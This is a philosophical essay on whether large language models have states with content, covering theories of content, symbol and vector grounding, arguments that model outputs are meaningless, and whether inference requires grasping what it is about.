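Philosophers have developed several theories of content, and we can compare them using one case. Suppose a vegetarian asks a language model what to order in a diner, and it writes, "Avoid the hamburger, because it contains beef." The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a *vector*, a long list of numbers. It learns these numbers while learning to predict the next token. As Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*,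 the approach goes back to the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, so we would expect the vector for "hamburger" to be close to the one for "cheeseburger" and far from the one for "trombone". The question for each theory is whether the vector for "hamburger" is about hamburgers.

According to *conceptual role* theories, a state gets its content from its links to other states of the same system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a computer state that represents kiwis because of its links to the states for "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to images of typical kiwis. William Rapaport has long defended a version he calls *syntactic semantics*. He thinks that understanding Chinese words consists in linking them to concepts, which are themselves syntax. If he is correct, the right kind of syntax is enough for meaning, and the second premise is false.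 The vector for "hamburger" does well by this standard, because its links to beef, buns and grills lead the model to warn the vegetarian.

The main difficulty is that the same network of links can fit different things. People on another planet might happen to have written exactly the same texts as we have, but eat something that looks and tastes like beef and comes from an animal unknown on Earth. A model trained there would have the same vectors and links as ours, but its vector for "hamburger" would seem to be about their food.

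*Causal* or *informational* theories therefore appeal to links with the world. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor both tried to explain content in terms of such relations. If a robot produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room" because of where it is, the sentence is about that robot, even if a reader thinks it is about another. The causal chain is longer for a language model. People cook and eat hamburgers and write about them, and the writing shapes the model's vector for the word, but most of us learned about quarks just as indirectly.

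Causal theories have trouble explaining error. If a veggie burger in a dim restaurant produces the same state in a diner's head as a hamburger does, the state seems to carry only the information that one or the other is in front of him, and he is right about that. Fodor answered that the link between veggie burgers and the state depends on the link between hamburgers and the state, but not the other way round. Veggie burgers produce the state only because they look like hamburgers, whereas hamburgers would produce it even if nobody had invented veggie burgers. Language models raise a further problem. The immediate cause of a model's state is always text, so a causal theorist has to explain why the state is about the food and not just about the word "hamburger".

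*Teleological* theories add that a state must have a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their defenders usually take a state's function to be whatever natural selection or a similar process selected it for. The best-known such theory is Ruth Millikan's *biosemantics*, which Polo Camacho and Symons (2021), in *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation*, describe as explaining content by the biological role of representations in organisms' lives. Millikan distinguishes the producer of a sign from its consumer, and Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the distinction to a monkey's call. What the call means depends on the monkeys who respond to it. If they dive into the bushes, which helps them only when an eagle is overhead, the call means that an eagle is overhead, and it is a false alarm if there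 is none.

For a language model, training can take the place of natural selection, since it strengthens whatever helps the model produce the right output. If the vector for "hamburger" has survived training because it carries information about hamburgers, then it is about hamburgers, and the model misrepresents them when it outputs that they contain ham. Dretske thought most machines lack the right history, and their states are at best like counterfeit money. But his account seems to allow a machine to acquire the right history by learning.

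It is odd, though, that content should depend on history. In one philosophical thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. Swampman says everything that the person would say, but on Dretske's view he means none of it. Similarly, if random noise on a disk happened to match every number in a trained language model, running it would give the vegetarian the same advice, but on Dretske's view only the trained model would have states about hamburgers. Combined with the first premise, this implies that the trained model might be intelligent but its exact duplicate could not be.

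Another problem is that a history of selection often fits more than one content. The frog's ancestors benefited from snapping at small dark things because these were insects, but also because they were food, so we cannot tell from selection alone which of these the frog represents. Philosophers generally count such indeterminacy against a theory (Bergman 2024, *Mind & Language*). This may be too strict for frogs, which have no use for the distinction, but a language model has to distinguish hamburgers from food in general.

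Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs, in the only sense in which anything does, if its behaviour can be predicted well enough by treating it as rational and ascribing suitable beliefs and desires to it. He calls this adopting the *intentional stance*. The theory does not depend on the system's wiring or history. Someone who supposes that the language model believes that hamburgers contain beef, and that it wants to be helpful, can predict what it will say to the vegetarian and to someone with a beef allergy. She could not make these predictions by studying the model's billions of numbers.

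The usual objection is that a useful description need not be true. People say that a car hates cold mornings, and they can predict from this that it won't start. Dennett could answer that this way of describing the car predicts very little else about it. If we refused to ascribe beliefs to the language model, however, we would miss a pattern in its answers that exists whether or not anyone notices it. This is a good answer, but it will not satisfy people who think that a system must already have contentful states before we can use them to explain its success. For Dennett, having such states just is being predictable in this way. He also rejects the distinction between original and derived content, so his view cannot support the claim that machines have original content.

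### From the robot reply to symbol grounding

The *robot reply* to Searle's Chinese Room draws on causal theories. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or eaten one, or have heard people relate hamburgers to things we already knew. People who give this reply therefore suggest putting the computer inside a robot with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, and letting it learn as a child does. They usually concede that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and reject only the further claim about actual machines.

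Searle answered that a camera would only give the computer more symbols. He imagined adding a ticker tape of digits to the room, along with more rules for combining the digits with the Chinese characters. The digits come from a video camera, but the man doesn't know that. The man now has more work to do, but he still doesn't know what the characters mean.

Fodor objected in 1980 that Searle had shown only that a man in a robot's head is the wrong kind of causal connection. It does not follow that every connection is wrong, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew the right one. His objection seems correct. The cells in our optic nerves don't know what their signals are about either, but we still see objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines the robot smashing up Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his notebooks. We would not hold him responsible, which suggests that what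 he understands does not settle what the robot understands.

Tim Crane argued that Searle would probably learn what the symbols meant if he memorized the rules and also began to act among Chinese people. Crane concluded that meaning might begin to arise once the outside world affected the room. But he thought that accepting this meant conceding Searle's main point, that thinking cannot be just manipulating symbols.

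The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the difficulty the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, with no other language to help, would look up one string of shapes and find only more shapes. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round. He wanted to know how symbols could mean something without an interpreter, and unlike Searle, he expected to find an answer.

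His own answer combined symbols with a neural network that would supply two further kinds of representation. *Iconic* representations preserve the patterns that objects make on the senses, while *categorical* ones pick out the features that help distinguish one kind of object from another. A system could ground the symbols for "horse" and "stripes" in this way, then learn what a zebra is from the description "striped horse" without seeing one.

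Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that Harnad has connected the symbols only with sensory representations, and has not explained how those representations refer to things in the world. They are right that his proposal is incomplete, but he could complete it with a causal or teleological theory, since horses do cause the sensory patterns connected with the symbol "horse". Harnad came to think that even a robot with grounded symbols would still lack the feeling of understanding.

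### The octopus

Language models made the problem pressing again, because they learned from text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages small talk well, but when a bear chases the islander and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help.

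Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. Those intentions usually concern things outside language, and a system that learns from text receives only the expressions. Bender and Koller concluded that such a system cannot learn what the expressions mean.

Language models can now say things that the octopus story predicted they could not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2024 ChatGPT readily explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". A language model learns from vastly more text than two islanders could exchange, and much of that text is about emergencies. But Bender and Koller's claim about meaning does not depend on the prediction. If the octopus had intercepted a message about fighting off bears, it could have passed on the advice without knowing what a bear is.

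Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill responded in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a word can have meaning because of its conceptual role, without any independent access to what it refers to. This is most plausible for logical words. If you are willing to infer "it is wet and it is cold" from its two parts, and each part from the whole, you seem to mean *and* by "and", even though nothing in the world corresponds to the word. The claim is also somewhat plausible for other words. Chemists once meant something by "phlogiston", although there was no such substance.

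Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a language model means anything even by "and". They point out that an "and" gate follows the same pattern as the word, but may only be controlling a light. The pattern has the meaning of "and" only if its inputs can be true or false. They are right that the pattern is not enough. But their objection works against Piantadosi and Hill only if the sentences that a language model joins with "and" cannot be true or false, so it needs a separate argument that the rest of the model's output has no meaning.

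Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that words such as names need a connection with the world, but argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that the text provides it. In a version of their example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, Lucy first reads about the mathematician Peano on an unreliable website, which credits him with proving the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her claim is false, but it is still about Peano because she got his name from a community that uses it to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think the same is true of language models, whose inputs are "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". The octopus could then refer to coconuts because the islanders do.

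Saul Kripke, the philosopher whose work inspired this view, added that to borrow a name's reference, you must intend to use the name as the people you got it from did. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that such an intention can be very slight, perhaps no more than an intention to belong to a linguistic community. They admit that they have no clear argument that language models can have this intention, but they see no clear argument against it either.

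### The meaning of words and the content of states

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is about words, while the first premise is about inner states, and either can have content without the other. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning, though nobody thinks the photocopier has thoughts about the book's subject. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have compared language models with copiers, arguing that the models' outputs may have a meaning derived from their training text. A dog that smells a hamburger, by contrast, may well have a state that is about the hamburger, but it produces no words. Even if a language model's word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, it would not follow that the model has content of its own.

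Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore ask whether the vectors themselves are grounded, and call this the *vector grounding problem*. They point out that people use "grounding" for at least five relations. It may connect a representation with sensory and motor representations, with other words, with a store of facts, with a shared interpretation that speakers reach in conversation, or with the thing it refers to. Only the last, *referential grounding*, connects it with the world. The others only lead from one representation to another, with a partial exception for logical words.

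In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière combine the causal and teleological theories into two conditions for referential grounding.

1. The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

They argue that language models meet the first condition because people live in the world and their writing carries information about it. They think models meet the second most clearly through fine-tuning, the further training in which developers reward a model for helpful, harmless and accurate answers. Whether an answer about hamburgers is accurate depends on hamburgers, so a state that survives fine-tuning because it helps the model answer such questions correctly has acquired the function of carrying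 information about hamburgers. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, as when a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develops states that track the position.

If they are right, content does not require a body. They also deny that a body is sufficient for content. In their view, a language model attached to a robot merely to translate instructions into movements gains no new content when the robot moves. They think more recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics are different because their training combines images, language and actions, so some of their states persist because they help the systems act successfully.

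One could argue that fine-tuning selects for information about people's opinions, because the people who rate a model's answers reward what they believe to be true. If raters generally thought that hamburgers contained ham, the model would learn to say so. But children also learn largely from corrections based on their teachers' beliefs, and we do not conclude that children only have thoughts about their teachers' opinions.

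Schüle raises a different doubt. He thinks fine-tuning mainly controls a model's output and does not significantly change its inner representations, and he notes that models had similar abilities before developers introduced such methods. This need not defeat the argument, since selection can give a function to something that already existed. Feathers, for example, may first have kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. Fine-tuning might likewise preserve a vector because of information it already carried.

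Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the vector grounding problem is still open. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what grounding gains us if it is not evidence that the model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that language models understand anything. But the first premise requires only content, so grounding would satisfy it, though it would not make the model intelligent.

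In the comments on their post, Wojciech Kryszak raises a harder objection, which is that engineers also tune simple devices, such as oven temperature controllers, so that their inner states guide successful behaviour. If tuning gives a language model's states content, it seems to do the same for the oven controller's. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, but the first premise would then be of little use to critics of AI, because almost any machine that regulates something would meet its requirement. If they reject it, they need a further condition that language models meet and oven controllers do not.

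### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument against language models also starts from words, and has two premises.

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have these intentions and attitudes.

They conclude that the outputs of language models have no meaning.

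Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she is talking about one. But what she said still seems false. If so, her meaning depends on her intention and not on the most sensible interpretation. They extend the point to all words, because any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. Even "There is something in the boot" could be about a car or a piece of footwear, depending on which variety of English the speaker is using. The intention need not be a conscious thought. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

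They give several reasons for the second premise. The tokenizer splits text by how often strings of characters occur, regardless of whether the strings are meaningful. Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors marks them as standing for language. The model is trained to predict tokens. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and says so because she believes it. They argue that a language model has no memories of trains or places, only of which tokens tend to occur together.

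They also claim that "bat" receives the same vector whether it means the animal or the cricket bat, so the vector could not determine which one the model means. But as Schüle explains, current models represent a word differently depending on its context, so "play" has a different representation in "the children play" than in "theatrical play". The model may begin with the same numbers for both, but it changes them based on the surrounding words.

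Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that we can still interpret the changed vectors in endlessly many ways. But the same is true of patterns of firing in a brain, and something must determine what those patterns are about. If causal history or function determines this, as many philosophers think, language models may have that too. The same reply applies to the claim that models store information only about tokens. A barometer's reading depends directly on air pressure, but it also carries information about an approaching storm.

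They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a language model trained on them would plausibly have the same numbers and produce the same outputs. They use this to argue, against Lederman and Mahowald, that language models respond to statistics and not to whether their outputs are intelligible. This example does not show that the outputs are meaningless. A causal theorist would expect the two models' outputs to mean different things even though the models are identical, just as the outputs of the model on the other planet were about a different food.

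Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better case against theories that make reference depend only on the training text. In a 2021 book, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggested that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if most of the information associated with the name "Muhammad" came from a famous boxer, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. The theory also needs to take account of the conversation, as any theory of how people use common names must.

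They say the outputs seem meaningful because we give them *ersatz meaning*. An ant might accidentally trace the words "A bat is stuck in the window" in the sand, and a passer-by would read them as a sentence. We similarly treat a language model's output as if a competent speaker had produced it, and we often learn something true by doing so. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and the model mentions bats, it is useful to assume that "bat" means the animal. The comparison explains how we could learn from meaningless text, but an ant could not go on to answer questions about bats, so the usefulness of a language model's answers needs an explanation beyond luck.

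### Cappelen and Dever's reversal

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Their argument starts from what it appears to do.

1. ChatGPT understands and answers questions, makes suggestions, and so on.
2. These abilities bring others with them. Answering a question requires some knowledge, for example, and knowledge requires belief.
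3. So ChatGPT has beliefs, desires, intentions and the rest.

They treat the first step as an observation, like noticing that a child has answered a question without having a theory of what happens in the child's head. They also insist they are not functionalists and that their argument does not depend on functionalism.

Much of their book answers people who think that language models lack something essential. They accuse some sceptics of the "just an X" fallacy, which is to infer from "it predicts text" that "it just predicts text". Being a basketball player does not make Michael Jordan just a basketball player. They also think it is a mistake to infer from a model's odd or false answers that it has no mind, since children give plenty of both.

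A more careful sceptic would argue, as Vannacci did, that text prediction fully explains what a language model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if the sceptic counts understanding questions as part of what the model does, he has conceded the point, and if he excludes it, he has assumed his conclusion. But he could avoid this dilemma by describing the behaviour neutrally, as producing certain strings in response to others, and then arguing that prediction explains all of it, though this would not fill the gaps in Vannacci's explanation.

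Cappelen and Dever observe that ChatGPT answers questions and infer that it has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept that anything that really answers a question has intentions. But they argue from how ChatGPT works that it lacks those intentions, and would conclude that it doesn't really answer. They think we pretend it does. Cappelen and Dever object that people can normally stop pretending, whereas we can't stop treating ChatGPT as if it answers questions. This is a good reason to think "pretend" may be the wrong word, but an impression can persist without being correct, as optical illusions do.

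The argument depends on how much we mean when we observe that ChatGPT answers questions. We also say that a satnav tells us the way home, and few people would infer that it has beliefs about the way home. If we mean no more than this about ChatGPT, the second step fails. If we mean that ChatGPT understands the questions, sceptics will deny that anyone has observed it. Cappelen and Dever could say that ChatGPT, unlike the satnav, can explain its answer, take back a mistake, and discuss almost anything else. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but we still have to weigh this evidence of understanding against what we know about how the system works.

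Cappelen and Dever, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, also consider the possibility that language models have contents unlike ours. A model might have acquired, through training, a state that carries information about something useful for predicting text about food but corresponds to no human concept. Its word "hamburger" could still refer to hamburgers because of how people use the word. The model would then have content of its own and so meet the first premise, but we could not tell what that content was from its advice to the vegetarian.

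## Whether reasoning requires a grasp of what the reasoning is about

We can ask what difference content would make to what a machine does, whether or not its states have any. Reasoning seems to need content most, because it moves from one claim to another, and only something that can be true or false can be a claim or support one. Feser relied on this when he included reasoning from one proposition to another in his definition of intelligence. Yet we can often check that a conclusion follows without knowing what the argument is about, and a machine may be able to do the same.

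### One argument in familiar and invented words

All spaniels are dogs, and all dogs are mammals, so all spaniels are mammals. Logicians call this a *syllogism*, an argument with two premises that share a term, in this case "dogs". It is *valid*, which means the conclusion must be true if the premises are. You can see why by drawing a circle around all the spaniels, a larger one around all dogs, and a still larger one around all mammals. The smallest circle has to lie inside the largest.

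We could draw the same circles for plons, trebbits and snools, which do not exist. The table gives this argument and a similar-looking one, each in both familiar and invented words.

| Pattern | Familiar words | Invented words | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A are B. All B are C. So all A are C. | All spaniels are dogs. All dogs are mammals. So all spaniels are mammals. | All plons are trebbits. All trebbits are snools. So all plons are snools. | Yes |
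| All A are C. All B are C. So all A are B. | All spaniels are mammals. All dogs are mammals. So all spaniels are dogs. | All plons are snools. All trebbits are snools. So all plons are trebbits. | No |

The second argument is invalid, even though all three sentences in its familiar version are true. If we replace "spaniels" with "cats", the premises are still true, but the conclusion becomes "all cats are dogs", which is false. The mistake is easier to notice in the version with invented words, because we have no beliefs about plons to distract us.

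A clerk could tell a valid argument from an invalid one by looking only at the positions of the words. He needs a rule that lets him write "All A are C" whenever he has "All A are B" and "All B are C". But he cannot use this rule to decide whether to believe the conclusion. Someone who knows about dogs can confirm that all spaniels are dogs, but nobody can check whether all plons are trebbits, because "plon" and "trebbit" are made-up words with no meaning.

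Whether an inference is valid can also depend on what its words mean. The argument "Light things are easy to carry, and the cream piano is light, so the cream piano is easy to carry" appears to have a valid form, but "light" means "not heavy" in the first premise and "pale" in the second. Logicians call this the *fallacy of four terms*, because a syllogism should have only three. Someone who compares only the spelling of the words will not notice it. Form is therefore a safe guide only when each word keeps the same meaning throughout, and in ordinary language, checking this usually requires someone who understands the words.

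### Boghossian's condition

An inference needs someone or something to make it, whereas an argument can be valid even if nobody has considered it. In *What is inference?* (2012), the philosopher Paul Boghossian asks what making an inference involves. In his main example, someone wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet and chooses her shoes accordingly.

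Her first two thoughts must do more than precede the third, since thoughts often follow one another without any connection, and they must do more than cause it. In an example Boghossian borrows from Alvin Plantinga, a man believes that he sees Aline, drops his coffee in surprise, and then believes that his shirt is stained. The first belief helped cause the last, but he did not infer one from the other. A more direct cause would not be enough either. Whenever a depressed man thinks he is having fun, he may immediately think how much suffering there is in the world, without inferring the second thought from the first.

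Boghossian thinks the missing element is the thinker's own view of how the thoughts are related. Following a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege, he proposes the *Taking Condition*, which is that someone infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. Her premises need not be true or actually support the conclusion, because people can reason badly.

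He gives two further reasons for accepting the condition. The first is that a scientist may not mind being told that her conclusion does not follow with certainty from her evidence, but a mathematician should be worried to hear this about a proof. The difference seems to lie in how each took her premises to support her conclusion. The second is that we doubt anyone could infer Fermat's Last Theorem in a single step from the basic axioms of arithmetic without knowing the proof, even though the theorem does follow from them. The Taking Condition explains why, since an ordinary person cannot see the axioms as supporting the theorem without the steps in between.

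*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) traces the appeal of the Taking Condition to its resemblance to a puzzle noticed by the philosopher G. E. Moore. It is very odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both parts could be true. It is similarly odd to draw a conclusion while denying that one's premises support it. The Taking Condition seems to explain this oddness, but according to the paper, we can ask for an explanation of the oddness without accepting the condition.

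If the condition is right, it strongly supports the first premise. Premises support a conclusion by being true or likely to be true, so anything that takes them to support it must have states about claims and their truth. Boghossian concludes that "reasoning is an operation on thought contents and not on symbols". On this view, the clerk who applies his rule to plons would not be reasoning about plons, though he might be reasoning about marks on paper.

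But Boghossian does not think reasoning requires much understanding of its subject. He imagines learning that if a space-time is Malament-Hogarth, it has no Cauchy surface, and that a certain space-time is Malament-Hogarth. Someone who knows very little about these physics terms can still confidently infer that this space-time has no Cauchy surface. They need to understand "if" and to take the sentences to be about something, but they could say almost nothing about what that is. Much ordinary reasoning may be like this.

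### Carroll's regress

The natural way to understand taking is as a belief that the conclusion follows from the premises. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a short dialogue in which the two characters discuss an argument from Euclid, shows why this view leads to trouble.

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) These two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing.
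- (Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes C down with the rest, but he still does not accept Z. Achilles then asks him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later Achilles is still writing down premises of this kind, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one and expects several million more.

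Achilles goes wrong by treating the step from the premises to the conclusion as another premise. However many premises he adds, someone still has to draw the conclusion. Hofstadter's hyphen system likewise needed a rule as well as axioms, because the axioms alone would never have produced a new string.

Explaining taking as a belief risks the same regress. Suppose the woman who thinks about the rain must also believe that her premises support her conclusion. If this belief is a further premise, she needs another belief that all her premises, including this one, support the conclusion, and so on. Boghossian considers whether the belief could be a background belief instead. But a premise differs from a background belief in that the conclusion rests on the premise, and the original question was what it is for a conclusion to rest on something.

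The belief may also be too sophisticated for many reasoners. In another of Boghossian's examples, a boy called Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees his friend Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, but he may have no idea what a premise is. Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, accepts a requirement of this kind. He concludes that a simple robot cannot reason because it cannot ask itself whether two propositions are consistent and let the answer guide what it believes, a standard that may also exclude Luke.

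Boghossian therefore looks for an account in which Luke could follow a rule of inference without having a belief about it. He compares Luke to someone whose policy is to answer every email at once. When a message arrives, she treats its arrival as a reason to reply, which looks very much like taking. But to follow her policy, she apparently has to know what it requires, notice that an email has arrived, and conclude that she must answer it, which is itself an inference. If inferring requires following a rule, and following a rule requires inferring, nobody could ever make an inference.

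We might try to avoid this by saying that she is disposed to answer emails when they arrive, or that an automatic process in her brain applies the rule. Boghossian replies that this explains how one thought regularly causes another but leaves out the taking. He concludes that we should accept rule-following as something we cannot analyse further, and admits that this makes it hard to see what natural process an inference could be. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) still defends the view that inference is something a person does.

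This conclusion makes the condition hard to use against machines. A critic who says that a machine never takes its premises to support anything has to explain what people do that the machine does not. If nobody can say what taking consists in, the critic can still point to his own experience of seeing that a conclusion follows. But he cannot learn from that experience what a machine would need to do the same. It is no easier for defenders of machines to show that a machine meets the condition.

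*Inference without Regress* offers a way to avoid the regress that would help the first premise even more. It holds that someone infers by understanding the premises and the conclusion so well that she sees that the premises could not be true and the conclusion false. She needs no further belief, so Achilles has nothing more to write. But we can see that if all plons are trebbits and all trebbits are snools, then all plons must be snools, without knowing what any of these things are. We understand only the word "all" and the pattern. The account also doesn't obviously cover a doctor who infers measles from a rash, since she knows that a patient could have the rash without the disease.

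### Inference without taking

Other philosophers reject the Taking Condition. Crispin Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, recommends dropping it. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Declan Smithies argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge we think we gain by inference, though he does not claim that it is incoherent.

Susanna Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning* supports this with cases in which people do not know what led them to a conclusion. In one, you are waiting at a post office while the clerk explains the prices to another customer, and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expression and how she handles the parcels, but you could not say so. In another, you usually eat three slices of pepperoni pizza, but tonight you stop after one and decide it is disgusting. Without realising it, you are responding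 to the salt, the grease, recent arguments against eating meat, and the fact that someone you dislike loves pepperoni.

Siegel counts both cases as inferences because we can assess the conclusions by what they depend on. The grease may be a fair reason to leave the pizza, but your enemy's tastes are a poor one. It is not clear what we would explain by adding that you must somehow take these things to support your conclusion, without being able to become aware of it. Boghossian could answer that if a conclusion simply came to a fully rational person and felt right, she would want to know how she had reached it before she accepted it. That seems a good description of careful reasoning, but people often reason less carefully.

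Siegel's account does not show that reasoning can do without content. She distinguishes inference from association by what the thinker responds to. Someone who associates salt with pepper may think of pepper whenever she has any thought about salt, such as that the soup is salty or that the roads need salt. But when she infers that the soup will taste better with more water, she is responding to the information that it is too salty, which can be true or false. Siegel also mentions a person who thinks that sixteen people fit in a room and then that the full moon is sixteen days away, because the two sentences have the same rhythm. He is not making an inference, because he is responding to the sound of the words rather than their meaning.

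In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that the basic kind of inference is an automatic move from some thoughts to another according to rules built into the mind. Because the rules are logical, they apply to the structure of a thought whatever it is about, much as in Fodor's formality condition. The person need not be aware of the rules or endorse them.

In one of their examples, Marcus endures humiliating treatment to join a student fraternity, while Trevor joins a similar one without such treatment. Marcus ends up liking his fraternity more than Trevor likes his. If Marcus had merely associated the fraternity with his ordeal, he should have liked it less. They suggest that he unconsciously reasoned that he is not stupid, and that it would be stupid to go through all that for a bad fraternity, so the fraternity must be good. They note that the effect disappears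 in people who have been led to think poorly of themselves, as we would expect if "I am not stupid" were one of the premises.

Under a rule of this kind, the content of the thoughts plays no part in the step from premises to conclusion, as in Fodor's view. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume that the thoughts have semantic as well as syntactic properties. Boghossian and Siegel assume this too. They disagree about whether a reasoner must know what she is doing, but agree that she moves between states that can be true or false. If we use "inference" as all four do, inference requires content, so a machine without content does not infer. Such a machine might still produce every conclusion that an inference would have led to.

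### Do calculators add?

Fred Dretske argued in 1985 that a pocket calculator does not add. If you press the keys for 2 + 9, it displays 11, but the numerals mean something only to you. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) argued that symbols have to matter to the thing that handles them before they count as information for it. According to Ansgar Beckermann's *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, Dretske's view is that people can respond to a symbol's meaning, whereas machines respond only to the symbol itself.

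Dretske began with the calculator because, if it really adds, it already has one of the abilities that people once thought raised them above animals, and he saw no reason to expect the remaining barriers between minds and machines to survive. He also said that the calculator lacks a connection between its symbols and the things they stand for. A person's belief that dogs are animals is about dogs partly because seeing and hearing dogs can bring such thoughts to mind, and a line about dogs in a computer's memory has no such connection with them.

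The best reply comes from Larry Hauser, in a 1991 debate published as *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005). Hauser calls his calculator Cal and argues that calculating is thinking and Cal calculates, so Cal thinks. Dretske would have to say that this syllogism commits the fallacy of four terms, because "calculates" means one thing for people and another for Cal. Hauser answers that nobody has found a difference that excludes Cal without excluding anyone else.

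Dretske's requirement of causal connections is plausible for dogs, but nobody has seen or heard the number two, and numbers do not cause anything. Dretske might instead require that a system be able to count things in the world. But Hauser points out that someone with no sensation of the outside world could still count his breaths, or how many times he had carried a digit while adding in his head. Cal can count key presses and how often it has repeated a step. If that person's counting is enough for his numerals to mean numbers, Cal's seems to be enough too. Hauser also thinks that Dretske asks too much even for colours, since someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red.

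Hauser is right that a connection with the senses cannot be what matters for numbers. But a child who can recite "two and nine make eleven" has not learned to add until she can also use the sum, for example to work out how many apples there will be if there are two and someone brings nine more. Cal makes no such use of its count of its own key presses, and it is not clear what connects that count with the answer it displays. So Dretske could say that numerals mean numbers to a system only if it can apply them to different kinds of things. This would exclude Cal, but not a robot that counted apples, parcels and people and adjusted its plans to the totals.

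Other replies reject the demand for meaning. *Interpretational Semantics* defines adding as being describable by the plus function, which assigns a sum to each pair of numbers. On that definition Cal adds, but so does the hyphen device, which can also be described as subtracting. Beckermann argues that a symbol's having a certain meaning never causes anything, even in people, and that some fact about the person affects their behaviour instead. Dretske thought machines could not respond directly to meaning, but if Beckermann is right, people don't either. Dennett rejects the contrast between people and machines altogether, and mocks the idea that people are "Unmeant Meaners", by analogy with Aristotle's description of God as the Unmoved Mover.

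It also matters which task we mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Each student calculated and understood the calculation, but none knowingly translated anything. Cal resembles one of the students, except that it may not understand the arithmetic either.

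### When content gets in the way

In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that people are inclined to accept arguments whose conclusions they believe, even when the arguments are invalid. This effect, known as *belief bias*, makes people more likely to accept arguments like the invalid one about spaniels. If people reasoned only by grasping what follows from what, their opinion of a conclusion should not affect their judgement of whether it follows.

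People's beliefs do not always interfere much with their judgements of logic. In a 2011 study by Handley and colleagues, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report, people read arguments of the form "If p, then q; p; so q" and judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. They were quicker and more accurate at judging whether it followed. When the two answers conflicted, as when a valid argument led to the conclusion that a feather is heavy, people were slower and less accurate at judging believability, but the conflict hardly affected their judgements of logic.

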